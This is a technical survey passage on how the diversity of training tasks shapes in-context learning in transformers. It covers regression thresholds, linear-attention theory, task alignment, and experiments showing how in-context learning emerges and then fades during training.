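If the general solution required a pool that covered the space of possible tasks, the threshold would rise extremely fast with the number of coefficients, D. Raventós and colleagues tested D = 8, 16 and 32, using contexts of 2D examples and increasing the noise with D to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. They used a larger, 12-layer transformer for these tests because it had to be able to perform ridge regression with 32 coefficients.

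The thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, so each doubling of D about doubled the threshold. With 32 coefficients, the transformer generalizes from a pool that covers almost none of the space of possible tasks. Even a grid with only two values per coefficient would have about 4.3 billion points, 65,536 times the number of tasks in a pool of 2¹⁶.

A pool of 2²⁰ tasks, which is above the threshold at every D, shows the same contrast. As D increased, the transformer's distance from ridge regression on new tasks hardly changed, while dMMSE's distance from ridge regression grew considerably. Raventós and colleagues tried only pool sizes that were powers of two, so each threshold is approximate. Three approximate thresholds are consistent with linear growth but can't establish it, though they do rule out growth anywhere near as fast as the grid's.

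The threshold also depends on the network and on how it is trained. Weight decay is a common setting that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each training step. As Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently, so the general solution appeared with fewer tasks. But the models above the threshold also ended up further from ridge regression, which made them less accurate.

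In the small transformer, adding layers or using longer vectors raised the threshold. In the standard transformer, longer vectors made no visible difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small model is limited by how many tasks it can store, and that the standard model is already large enough to avoid this limit. That would also fit the small model's lower threshold, but researchers disagree about whether storage or speed of learning sets the threshold.

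### Comparing the weights

Besides studying predictions, Raventós and colleagues asked whether transformers trained on large pools have weights similar to those of a transformer trained on unlimited tasks, which has no pool to memorize. They trained four copies of the small transformer at each pool size and four more with unlimited tasks. All the copies started from the same weights and saw the same inputs and noise, so they differed only in which tasks were drawn.

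They then averaged the weights of a model trained on a finite pool of tasks and a model trained on unlimited tasks, and measured the resulting network's loss on the finite pool. If two networks solve a problem in different ways, their average usually works badly, just as the average of two good routes through a city may run through buildings. The loss barrier is the averaged network's loss minus the average loss of the two originals. A low barrier means that one can move between the two sets of weights without passing through much worse networks.

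The barrier was small with about 2¹³ tasks or more and large with fewer. The weights were also closer together when the pool was large. This suggests that models well above the threshold reach much the same solution as a model that couldn't have memorized anything. The match is less clear just above the threshold. For the small model, the crossing curves put the threshold below 2¹² tasks, yet the barrier was still large at 2¹². A model's predictions can apparently move towards ridge regression while its weights are still some way from those of a model trained on unlimited tasks.

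### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) repeated the regression experiment with a two-layer transformer and half the noise variance, σ² = 0.125. Each larger pool contained all the tasks in the smaller ones, so the researchers could compare the models on a task they had all seen. Differences between the models therefore could not come from the choice of test task.

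At the end of training, Carroll and colleagues' models trained on up to 128 tasks matched dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more matched ridge regression. Models trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended in between. The researchers also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the predictions of all the models throughout training. This analysis didn't specify either predictor in advance, yet the direction with the second-most variation corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression. So this direction reflects a real difference among the trained models, rather than the researchers' choice to measure distance to these two predictors.

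The change at a few hundred tasks doesn't contradict the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 that Raventós and colleagues reported, because the two numbers measure different things. Carroll and colleagues recorded how their models behaved at the end of training, while Raventós and colleagues recorded the number of tasks at which more data began to have the opposite effect. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the standard model of Raventós and colleagues began to depart from dMMSE at only about 64 tasks. The networks, noise levels and training schedules also differed, so each threshold is specific to its experiment.

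The widest replication comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who trained transformers on urn, regression and classification problems with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks. They also varied the context length, the dimension of the tasks and the width of the multi-layer perceptrons. This gave 72 combinations of conditions, each with 11 training runs, most of them 100,000 steps long. As the pool grew, the models consistently shifted from behaving like f_mem to behaving like f_gen. In classification, they answered from stored labels when there were few item-label pairs and copied from the context when there were many.

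Models with wider multi-layer perceptrons memorized more often and switched to learning in context only at larger pools of training tasks, consistent with what Raventós and colleagues saw in their small transformer. The urn models had only one layer, so the effect can't require the circuits of two or more layers that some explanations of in-context learning rely on.

Turnbull and Simon found that task diversity has a similar effect in a model without attention. They used a random feature network, which passes the whole context through a fixed layer of random weights and trains only the final step that combines the results. With eight coefficients, 15 examples and the same noise as in the original experiment, the network's error on new tasks followed that of dMMSE up to 4 training tasks. The error then moved towards that of ridge regression until about 64 tasks, but never quite reached it.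 Since the network can't adapt its internal features, the effect of task diversity doesn't depend on learning special circuits.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyzes mathematically how a simplified model trains, and measures diversity by the number of training prompts. With ten coefficients and contexts of 100 examples, the training loss fell steadily with either 10 or 100 prompts, but the test loss rose during training with 10 prompts and fell with 100. More training thus had opposite effects on generalization at low and high diversity, much as more data did in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.

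All these experiments changed the number of tasks, but a larger random pool also differs from a smaller one in other ways, such as having an average closer to zero and tasks spread more evenly in all directions. Turnbull and Simon argue that such statistics matter and the number itself does not. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats the size of the region the tasks come from as a separate kind of diversity.

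## Does the number of tasks matter, or how they are spread?

A pool of training tasks can be large without being diverse. For example, a million regression vectors might all point within a few degrees of the same direction. A transformer trained on them could learn a method that works for any vector in that narrow region, including new ones, but fails for vectors that point elsewhere. Raventós and colleagues could not have detected this failure, because they drew their training tasks and new test tasks from the same Gaussian distribution, which covers all directions evenly. To separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their spread, an experimenter has to train on tasks from one region and test on tasks outside it.

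### Tasks from part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard and colleagues varied how widely the training tasks were spread. Each task is a vector of D = 10 coefficients with length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. They chose one direction as the pole and trained each transformer only on tasks within an angle φ of it. On a globe, φ = 90° covers the northern hemisphere, φ = 120° reaches 30° south, and φ = 180° covers the whole surface. They trained twelve models, with φ from 15° to 180°, and tested each on narrow bands of tasks at different distances from the pole. Every training sequence had a new task, about 7.4 million in all, so a shortage of tasks can't explain any failure.

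When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, the error was low and about equal everywhere, even near the opposite pole, far from any training task. The models trained on narrower regions had a specialized solution that beat ordinary least squares on short contexts from their region, because knowing roughly where the task lies makes up for having few examples. The models trained on wider regions performed much like least squares.

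A predictor with the lowest possible training loss would fail near the opposite pole. It would assign zero probability to tasks outside the training region, so its best estimate would be the vector on the region's edge closest to the true one. With φ = 120° and a task 175° from the pole, these two vectors are 55° apart, which gives a squared error of 2 − 2cos 55°, or 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The transformers did much better than this predictor, and from φ = 45° on they beat the corresponding predictor for their own training region.

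The training loss favors that predictor only weakly, though. Without noise, least squares is exact after ten examples, so it matches that predictor on about 40 of the 50 predictions in each sequence. With noise, knowing the region helps throughout the sequence, which may be why the change moved to about 135° when Goddard and colleagues added noise of variance 0.25.

They then varied both kinds of diversity, training 480 models on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks at each of the twelve angles. Three outcomes appeared:

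- With few tasks, the models failed on new tasks both near the pole and on the far side.
- With many tasks from a narrow region, they succeeded near the pole only.
- With many tasks from a wide region, they succeeded in both places.

Success on the far side depended on both the number of tasks and their spread, since the boundary between success and failure ran diagonally across the grid of angles and pool sizes. The models also needed more tasks to do well near the pole when the region was wide, presumably because the same number of tasks is sparser in a wide region.

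The angle of 120° hardly depended on the size of the network or the problem. Models with two, three and ten layers changed at the same angle. So did models for different values of D, down to D = 3, but the threshold in the number of tasks rose with D. A 120° region covers 75% of the sphere's surface for D = 3 and about 94% for D = 10, so the change doesn't happen when training covers a fixed share of the task space.

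The angle at which the change came varied between experiments. It was about 135°, rather than 120°, when the targets were yes-or-no labels. When each task was a small nonlinear network with 12 parameters, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the experimenters drew the parameters.

### An exactly solvable model

Theory has made more progress on the number of tasks, at least for a simplified transformer. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the error of a single layer of linear attention on linear regression. A standard attention layer passes its match scores through an exponential function and rescales them to add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores. With some of the weights fixed at zero, such a layer estimates the coefficients as

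ŵ = Γ(Xᵀy/C)

Lu and colleagues also keep a term based on the squared targets. The part in brackets multiplies each input in the context by its target and takes the average. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, this average approaches the true coefficients as the context grows. Γ is a D × D matrix that is adjusted during training and then stays fixed.

Ridge regression has the same form, but it replaces Γ with a matrix calculated from the inputs in each context. Linear attention can't do this, so its matrix has to account for typical inputs instead of the actual ones. In the earlier example with one coefficient and one observation, ridge regression estimates 0.40, while the best linear-attention model for contexts of that length estimates only 0.15.

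Linear attention can't compute dMMSE either. The weights in dMMSE depend exponentially on the errors, whereas the estimate above doubles if all the targets double. Given enough training sequences, the best Γ depends only on the pool's second moments, which measure how large the coefficients are in each direction and how they vary together. The pool of +1 and −1 has the same second moments as a bell curve with variance 1, so the model estimates 0.15 for both, while dMMSE estimates 0.96 for the pool. Turnbull and Simon attribute memorization to higher-order statistics of the pool, which don't affect this Γ.

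Γ can store which directions the pool covers. A pool of M tasks covers at most M independent directions. If M is smaller than D, a model can ignore the directions the pool doesn't cover without increasing its training loss.

### The ratio of tasks to dimensions

Lu and colleagues get exact results by letting D grow to infinity. The number of tasks M and the context length C grow in proportion to D, while the number of training sequences S grows in proportion to D². It takes about D examples to estimate D coefficients, about D tasks to cover D directions, and about D² sequences to determine the D² entries of Γ. Some steps of the calculation are not rigorous, but simulations with D around 100 agree with it closely.

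They measured memorizing by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on pool tasks, which is zero for ridge regression. With long contexts, many training sequences, no noise and targets of variance 1, the gap is

1 − M/D for M < D, and 0 for M > D

With 25 tasks in 100 dimensions, for example, an average of three quarters of a new task's squared length lies in directions the pool does not cover, and the model misses exactly that part. Once the number of tasks M reaches the dimension D, the pool covers every direction. Noise widens the gap when M is below D but does not move the transition. The transition is smoother with shorter contexts, and for large pools the gap shrinks in proportion to D/M. For dMMSE to close the gap, the number of tasks would have to grow exponentially with D.

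The three thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured also grew roughly in proportion to D. But for D = 8, the theory puts the transition at 8 tasks, while the standard transformer's threshold was above 16,000. A likely reason is that linear attention can't store individual tasks, so it has nothing left to memorize once the pool covers every direction.

Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with standard attention and multi-layer perceptrons, and in these the gap closed at a value of M somewhat below D. They trained these networks repeatedly on the same 10D² sequences (4,000 for D = 20), whereas Raventós and colleagues used many millions of fresh ones. That may have been too little data for the networks to memorize tasks individually.

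### When more sequences make the error worse

The same theory shows that the error can rise as training sequences are added. For unlimited tasks and very long contexts, the error on new tasks is

1 − s + σ²/(1 − s) for s < 1, and σ²s/(s − 1) for s > 1

where s = S/D². With σ² = 0.01, this gives:

| Training sequences as a multiple of D² | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
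| Error on new tasks | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | Unbounded | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. At the peak, the model has just enough parameters to fit every training sequence exactly, including the noise, but doing so requires extreme values of Γ. With more sequences, an exact fit is impossible and the noise averages out. A penalty on large weights lowers the peak.

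The transformers with standard attention also showed a peak, at a number of sequences that grew roughly with D². But double descent requires a model to train on a fixed set of sequences until it fits them. Lu and colleagues don't expect double descent when every training sequence is new, as in most of the experiments on task diversity.

### How many tasks are enough?

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, had earlier proved an upper bound for nearly the same model. In their setup each task supplies one training sequence, and the model makes one update per task. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks exponentially with training, the model's error exceeds that of the best possible Γ by at most about

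D_eff/M

The effective dimension D_eff is roughly the number of entries in Γ that training can adjust because the inputs vary enough in the corresponding directions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, D_eff can reach D², and the model needs more than D² tasks. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, D_eff is much smaller. When each direction has half the variance of the one before, the bound becomes about (C² + log²M)/M, which doesn't depend on D, so the required number of tasks need not grow with D.

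Wu and colleagues require D² tasks because they never reuse a task, so every additional sequence needs an additional task. Lu and colleagues' theory reuses tasks, so the transition can occur at M = D, since about D tasks together supply about D² sequences.

Wu and colleagues also compared the best linear-attention model with ridge regression. If test contexts are about as long as training contexts, the two errors are of the same order, provided the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. If the lengths differ, linear attention can do worse, because the best Γ depends on the context length. In the example with one coefficient, the best Γ is 0.31 for contexts of one example and 0.64 for contexts of four, so a model trained on contexts of four still multiplies by 0.64 when it gets only one example.

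### Do the training tasks resemble the test tasks?

Real test tasks rarely come from exactly the training distribution. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear-attention theory to training and test tasks that vary by different amounts in different directions. Both still come from Gaussian distributions centered on zero.

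The error then includes a misalignment term, which is large if the test tasks vary most in directions where the training tasks vary little. A simpler measure of misalignment divides the test tasks' variance in each direction by the training tasks' variance and adds up the results. Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. Test tasks with variance 2 score about 1.1 if they vary only in the first direction and 10 if they vary only in the second. The exact measure also accounts for how well the training distribution can be inferred from M tasks, limited contexts and noisy targets.

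More training tasks can therefore increase the error on some test tasks. In the solvable model, the error fell steadily with M when the test tasks matched the training tasks, but it could rise when the test tasks lay along the weakest training directions. A plausible explanation is that a larger pool makes it clearer how little those directions matter in training, so the model shrinks its estimates along them.

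With few tasks, training on a distribution concentrated on the strongest directions of the test distribution gave a lower error than training on the test distribution itself, because learning a few directions well was better than learning many badly. The advantage faded as M/D grew.

For a two-layer transformer with standard attention and D = 20, the misalignment term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the difficulty of the test distributions. The simple ratio of variances reached 0.96, so the corrections add little predictive power.

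Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, instead varied how often training includes extreme tasks. A distribution with heavy tails produces values far from its center more often than a bell curve does. They proved that for the best possible predictor, the bound on the error in identifying a task w grows with

log(1/π(w))/C

where π(w) is the probability density of w in training. Rare tasks thus require more examples. For a single coefficient ten standard deviations from the center, the logarithm is about 50 under a bell curve. Under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about 9 (leaving out constants in both cases).

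The drawback is that a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution represents it poorly, and a second bound shows how this affects the trained model's error. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the trade-off must occur, but it did occur in experiments with transformers. With unlimited training tasks, light tails gave the lowest regression error for small shifts between training and test tasks, and heavy tails did for large shifts. When Azizian and Hasan limited the number of training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

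### Groups of tasks that share structure

Diversity can also mean a mixture of different kinds of task. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) model each kind as a group of regression vectors confined to a few directions, with some directions shared by all groups. For comparison, they draw tasks from a single group that covers the same directions evenly.

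With two groups, every task uses the shared directions but only half the tasks use any other direction. The shared directions therefore have twice the average signal, and linear attention learns them first. The others then follow quickly. If κ is the fraction of each group's directions that both groups share, mixing the groups multiplies the length of the initial plateau in training by about

(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

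The saving is greatest at κ ≈ 0.17, where the plateau is 17% shorter. There is no saving if the groups share all their directions or none. The derivation assumes very long contexts, very small starting weights and a simplified relation between the two stages of learning. However, a GPT-2-style transformer also left its plateau sooner with mixed groups.

After training, linear attention can handle any combination of the training directions. If one group contains only vectors along the first axis and another only vectors along the second, the model also works for diagonal vectors, which never occur in training. It fails for directions outside the combined span. The single group has the same span, so in this theory, mixing groups speeds up training but doesn't extend what the final model can do.

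### One pool, two architectures

All these measures describe the tasks alone. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) show in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* that the same pool of tasks can be diverse enough for one network and too small for another. In their tasks, the target is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs, and only the weights change from task to task. A "kernel learner" expands the inputs into a fixed set of nonlinear features and then applies linear attention. A "feature learner" applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then learns a nonlinear function of the result.

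Both networks trained on the same 24 tasks with D = 32. After 1.2 million training sequences, the kernel learner had the lower error on pool tasks, 0.037 against 0.046, but did much worse on new tasks, 0.657 against 0.354. This is largely because the kernel learner has 559 features, so the pool has only 0.04 tasks per feature, compared with 0.75 tasks per dimension for the feature learner. M/D should therefore be calculated with the dimension in which the attention layer works, which may be much larger than the task's. The kernel learner's advantage on pool tasks disappeared with larger pools.

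The theory behind these results uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, though its predictions closely matched the experiments. It also requires the nonlinear function to have a linear component, and the feature learner is trained in two separate stages.

### What the definitions predict

| Measure of diversity | What it captures | Prediction or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks, M | How many different tasks occur in training | Above a threshold, the model handles new tasks from the same distribution |
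| Angle φ (Goddard and colleagues) | How far the tasks extend from a central direction | Above about 120° without noise, the model handles tasks in every direction |
| Ratio M/D (Lu and colleagues) | Whether the pool covers all directions | The gap between new and pool tasks closes at M = D |
| Alignment (Letey and colleagues) | Whether training tasks vary in the directions that matter at test time | More tasks help if alignment is good and can harm if it is poor |
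| Tail weight (Azizian and Hasan) | How often extreme tasks occur in training | Heavy tails help with remote tasks but require more training tasks |
| Shared directions (Kwon and colleagues) | How much different groups of tasks overlap | Training is up to 17% faster, and the model works only within the combined span |

These measures give different predictions for the transformer trained on a 15° region. It had an unlimited supply of tasks, far more than D, and they spanned all ten dimensions, since even a narrow region contains ten independent vectors. The number of tasks, M/D and span therefore all predict that it would work on the whole sphere, which it did not. The density π(w) correctly predicts this failure because it is zero outside the region. But it also predicts failure on the far side for φ = 120° and above, where the transformers succeeded.

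Linear attention can't reproduce the change at 120°. In the formula ŵ = Γ(Xᵀy/C), reversing the sign of a task reverses the targets and therefore the predictions, so the error is the same at both poles. The model would do worst on tasks at right angles to the poles. Explaining the 120° angle requires a theory of standard attention or of the other nonlinear parts of a transformer.

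## Does in-context learning last when training continues?

In-context learning often doesn't last in small transformers. An early sign came from the small regression models of Raventós and colleagues, where those with few training tasks approached ridge regression and later turned back towards dMMSE. Models trained on Markov chains can do the same, at a time that depends on M. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments on classifying handwritten characters, in which in-context learning can rise to a peak and then disappear while the training loss falls throughout.

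### Which data favor in-context learning

Chan and colleagues first asked what kind of training data produces in-context learning. Ordinary classifiers train on data in which every class appears at random and about equally often. Words in a text instead tend to cluster, a pattern known as burstiness. A surname, for example, may be missing from a thousand pages and then occur ten times on one.

To imitate this, the researchers made some of their training sequences bursty. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight labeled images. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by repeating the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the characters are random, and the context almost never contains the query's character.

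Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences learned better in context and stored less in their weights. But burstiness alone was not enough. With 90% of the sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters, which corresponds to M here, grew from 100 to 1,600. It improved again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and mirroring the original characters. With more characters, each one appears less often, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because models trained on 1,600 characters were slower to memorize labels even after the same number of exposures to each character.

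In-context learning also became stronger when labels were harder to store. In one experiment, each character had several possible labels, and each sequence used one of them. In another, Chan and colleagues varied how much the images of a character differed, from a single repeated image, to noisy copies, to 20 drawings by different people. To their surprise, more variation led to more in-context learning. Variation makes labels harder both to store and to copy, but it hampered storing them more than copying them.

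In all these experiments, models that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other. The exception came from making some characters much more common than others. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the character with rank x is proportional to

1/x^α

The exponent α sets how skewed the character frequencies are. With α = 0, all 12,800 characters are equally common. With α = 1, the ten most common characters account for about 29% of all draws, and with α = 2, about 94%. At α = 0, the models learned only in context. As α increased, they lost this ability and began to recall the common characters. At α = 1, they did both well. They did not memorize the rare characters at any value of α.

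Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1, although Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on how the model is trained. The two abilities also coexisted less well than the standard test suggests. That test scores only the two labels in the context. When the researchers scored all labels, the models trained at α = 1 often gave a label that was not in the context.

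The type of network mattered too. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. They never learned in context in 60 runs with different settings, although they had as many layers as the transformers and vectors of the same size.

All these runs ended after 500,000 steps. By then, some models trained on less bursty data were already losing their in-context learning. This is unsurprising, because the context doesn't help with sequences that aren't bursty, so those models had to store labels anyway. The models trained on the most bursty data showed no decline.

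### A hundred times as many steps

Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps under the conditions that had looked most favorable for in-context learning. They used 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each, a 12-layer transformer, and only bursty sequences, so the model could always answer correctly by copying from the context.

In-context accuracy was still rising at the point where the earlier runs had stopped. It then peaked and gradually disappeared, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. This happened with both random seeds.

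Training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss kept falling, so neither showed that in-context learning was fading. The loss can fall even when every answer is correct because it also depends on the model's confidence. For a correct label, the loss is 0.010 if the model gives it a probability of 99%, and 0.001 at 99.9%. The network had ample opportunity to memorize the images, since each of the 32,000 drawings appeared about 450,000 times over a full run.

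The researchers then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend (lower with 18 layers than with 12) | About equally steep |
| Longer vectors | Higher | More gradual |
| More characters | Higher | More gradual |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher | Steeper |
| Zipf distribution with α = 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Gradual |
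| Zipf distribution with α = 2 | In-context learning never appears | – |

Adding characters also adds images, so Singh and colleagues compared two data sets with 256,000 images each. One had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each, and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 drawings of each. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters. With 1,600 characters, it did worse with 160 drawings of each than with 20, so variation among the drawings helps only up to a point. More characters helped in-context learning much as task diversity does in regression, except that here they only postponed the fading.

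In-context learning also faded in an experiment that replaced the images with embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words or pieces of words. The embeddings came from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The researchers grouped similar embeddings into 3,200 classes of five and gave each class a label. They made eight such data sets, and in all of them in-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner than it had with characters. With one random initialization it never appeared. Because the network was still a small transformer that learned labels, the experiment does not show whether large language models lose the ability to learn in context as they train.

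### Grokking in reverse

In some experiments, a network memorizes its training examples and begins to generalize to new ones only after much more training. This late generalization is called grokking. Singh and colleagues describe the fading of in-context learning as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

Keeping the weights small can promote grokking, so they tested whether it could also keep in-context learning from fading. They used L2 regularization, which adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. As they raised the constant, in-context learning declined more slowly and finally stopped declining, at least for the length of the runs. In-weights learning rose briefly and faded instead. With a constant above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, and the networks didn't learn the labels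 either, apparently because the penalty was too strong for both solutions.

Singh and colleagues conclude that learning in context needs smaller weights than storing labels does. Experiments that penalized only some of the weights support this. Penalizing the multi-layer perceptrons or the image encoder reduced the fading, but penalizing only the attention layers did not stop it. Earlier research had found that transformers store facts mainly in their multi-layer perceptrons, so the penalty seems to preserve in-context learning by making labels harder to store.

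It is still unclear why stored labels would interfere with in-context learning that already works. Singh and colleagues suspected that the two solutions compete for space in the vectors that pass through the network, which would explain why longer vectors slowed the fading. But longer vectors might instead have slowed it by improving in-context learning itself. To test this, they trained more networks on data that allowed only one of the two solutions. Longer vectors consistently helped networks that had to store labels, but not networks that had to learn in context. The slower fading therefore probably came from less competition, though this evidence is indirect.

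### The strategy that takes over

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* studied the change inside a much smaller network, with two attention layers and no multi-layer perceptrons. ("Coopetition" means cooperation between competitors.) Each sequence had two labeled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 characters. One of the labeled images always showed the same character as the query.

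In-context learning again appeared and faded, but plain recall did not replace it. At the end of training, when the query's label was missing from the context, the network picked the right one among 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time, about ten times the rate of random guessing. When the context contained the correct label but paired it with the wrong character, the network preferred it to the other label 98.7% of the time.

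This hybrid of the two strategies is called "context-constrained in-weights learning" (CIWL). The network uses its stored associations to choose a label from the context and then copies it.

From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both abilities. The test with swapped labels shows which one determined the answer. At first the network mostly gave the label that the context attached to the query's character. Later it did so about half the time, and in the end it always gave the label from training.

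Both strategies finish in the same way. In the second layer, attention looks back from the query to one of the labels and copies it. The difference lies in what the first layer has done before:

- In in-context learning, the first layer adds information about each image to the label that follows it. The second layer then picks the label whose image resembles the query.
- In the hybrid strategy, attention in the first layer stays on the label itself. The second layer has to match the query directly with the label, which works only if training has linked the two.

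To test this account, the researchers combined the first layer from each stage of training with the second layer from the end of training. The combined networks behaved almost exactly as the original had at each stage. They even learned in context at the stages when the original had, although their second layer came from a network that no longer did. When the researchers kept the first layer from one stage and took the second layer from later stages, the behavior did not change. So after the initial phase of training, the change from one strategy to the other happens entirely in the first layer.

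### A rival that helps

In the experiments, in-context learning formed more easily when a competing strategy could also work, which may help explain why it appears at all even though it eventually loses out. When the researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the small network hardly made progress. With fixed labels, the same network had learned in context quickly.

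Next they took the second layer of the network at the end of the ordinary run, put it in the struggling network, and kept it unchanged. In-context learning then emerged rapidly. But the transplanted layer came from a network that had once learned in context, and it might have kept something from that time. So the researchers trained another network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and transplanted its second layer instead. This worked if they took the layer after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. Layers taken earlier did not help, and those taken later had probably become too specialized. So for a while, a network learning the hybrid strategy also builds half of what in-context learning needs.

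The researchers also switched the network trained only on the hybrid strategy to ordinary sequences at different stages. In-context learning appeared and faded as usual after an early switch, but never appeared after a late one. It can apparently form only while the hybrid is incomplete. That may be why Chan and colleagues needed so many characters, since a network with few labels to store may finish the hybrid before in-context learning can develop. The two-layer network likewise failed to learn in context from 1,600 characters with five drawings each.

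*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* also rules out two simpler explanations for why in-context learning emerges. One is that it is a necessary step on the way to the hybrid. The hybrid developed on much the same schedule when the researchers made in-context learning impossible by preventing the first layer from attending to the previous item. The other is that the random starting weights happened to lie close to an in-context solution. The researchers identified the three attention operations in the first layer that in-context learning relied on, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three switched off. In-context learning still emerged, slightly later.

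The results come from a very small network, and one variant behaved differently. When the network included multi-layer perceptrons and was trained on only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then came back. The researchers focused on networks without these perceptrons partly because such reversals make it hard to predict how training will end.

### A model with four vectors

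The researchers condensed their explanation into a loss function that has no transformer in it:

L = (|a\*b\*c\* − abc|² + μ) × |d\*b\*c\* − dbc|² + α|ad|²

Here α is the strength of competition, not the Zipf exponent. Training adjusts the vectors a, b, c and d, and the starred vectors are their fixed targets. A product such as abc stands for the table of all products of one entry from each vector. The vector a represents the first layer's contribution to in-context learning, and d represents its contribution to the hybrid. Both strategies share b and c, which represent the second layer.

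The first bracket measures how far in-context learning is from complete, and the factor after it does the same for the hybrid. Because the two are multiplied, if μ were zero, completing either strategy would make the product zero. When μ is positive, only completing the hybrid can make it zero. The last term adds a penalty when a and d are both large, since the first layer can't fully support both strategies.

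The effect is easy to check if every vector is a single number, every target is 1, and μ and α are both 0.1:

| State | a | b | c | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both strategies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the simulations, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made d slower to learn. The vector a almost reached its target together with b and c. Then d caught up, and a shrank back to zero. With μ = 0, in-context learning formed first and stayed.

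The researchers designed the loss to produce a rise and a fall, so seeing both is weak evidence for their explanation. A detail they had not planned is more persuasive. In the simulation, the hybrid briefly got slightly worse when in-context learning was nearly complete. When they went back to the real transformer's loss curves, they found the same small setback.

Other theories of fading start from different assumptions. For example, *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model with a gate that selects either an in-weight predictor or an in-context predictor.

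### Removing the disadvantage

According to the four-vector model, in-context learning would last if it could reach as low a loss as the hybrid. That is harder in the character experiments because in-context learning has to compare the query with another drawing of the same character, which varies, while the hybrid compares it with a label, which is always the same. Singh and colleagues had already suspected that attention can't match different drawings sharply enough to compete with stored labels in the long run.

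The researchers therefore changed the training data so that the context contained the same drawing as the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the whole data set, so labels were no easier to store than before. In the two-layer network, in-context learning persisted, and accuracy on the test with swapped labels approached 100%. In-context learning also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer setup of Singh and colleagues, but this evidence is weaker because it had not completely faded in the comparison run.

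In-context learning therefore appears more readily when drawings of a character vary from one sequence to the next, because the character's label is harder to store. But it is more likely to fade if the drawings vary within a sequence, which makes copying from the context less reliable.

### Deliberate forgetting

A network that learns in context may still depend on what it has stored about the items. A reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun without having seen the word before. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tests for this ability by replacing a word's embedding with random numbers. If the model still solves the task, its in-context learning is called "structural".

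They trained small models on an artificial language with 10,000 nouns and adjectives. The models had to work out whether a query word was a noun or an adjective, and then arrange the words in a pattern that depended on the answer. The word order always revealed the answer, but a model could also memorize it for each word. One word in ten could be either, so memorizing alone could reach at most 95%. (Without these ambiguous words, no in-context solution emerged.)

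Accuracy on random embeddings peaked early in training and then fell to zero, whether all words were equally common or some were much more common than others. Most models still used the context for words seen in training, so an ordinary test of in-context learning would not have detected this decline. Anand and colleagues saw the same early peak in language models trained on English text. L2 regularization, which had worked for Singh and colleagues, did not preserve the structural ability.

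Resetting the embeddings during training preserved in-context learning. The method, called active forgetting, comes from research on adding new languages to existing models. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers replaced all the embeddings with new random numbers, so the network could not rely on them for long. After enough training, accuracy on unseen words was nearly perfect. The drawback is that the network can no longer store useful information in its embeddings, even for common words.

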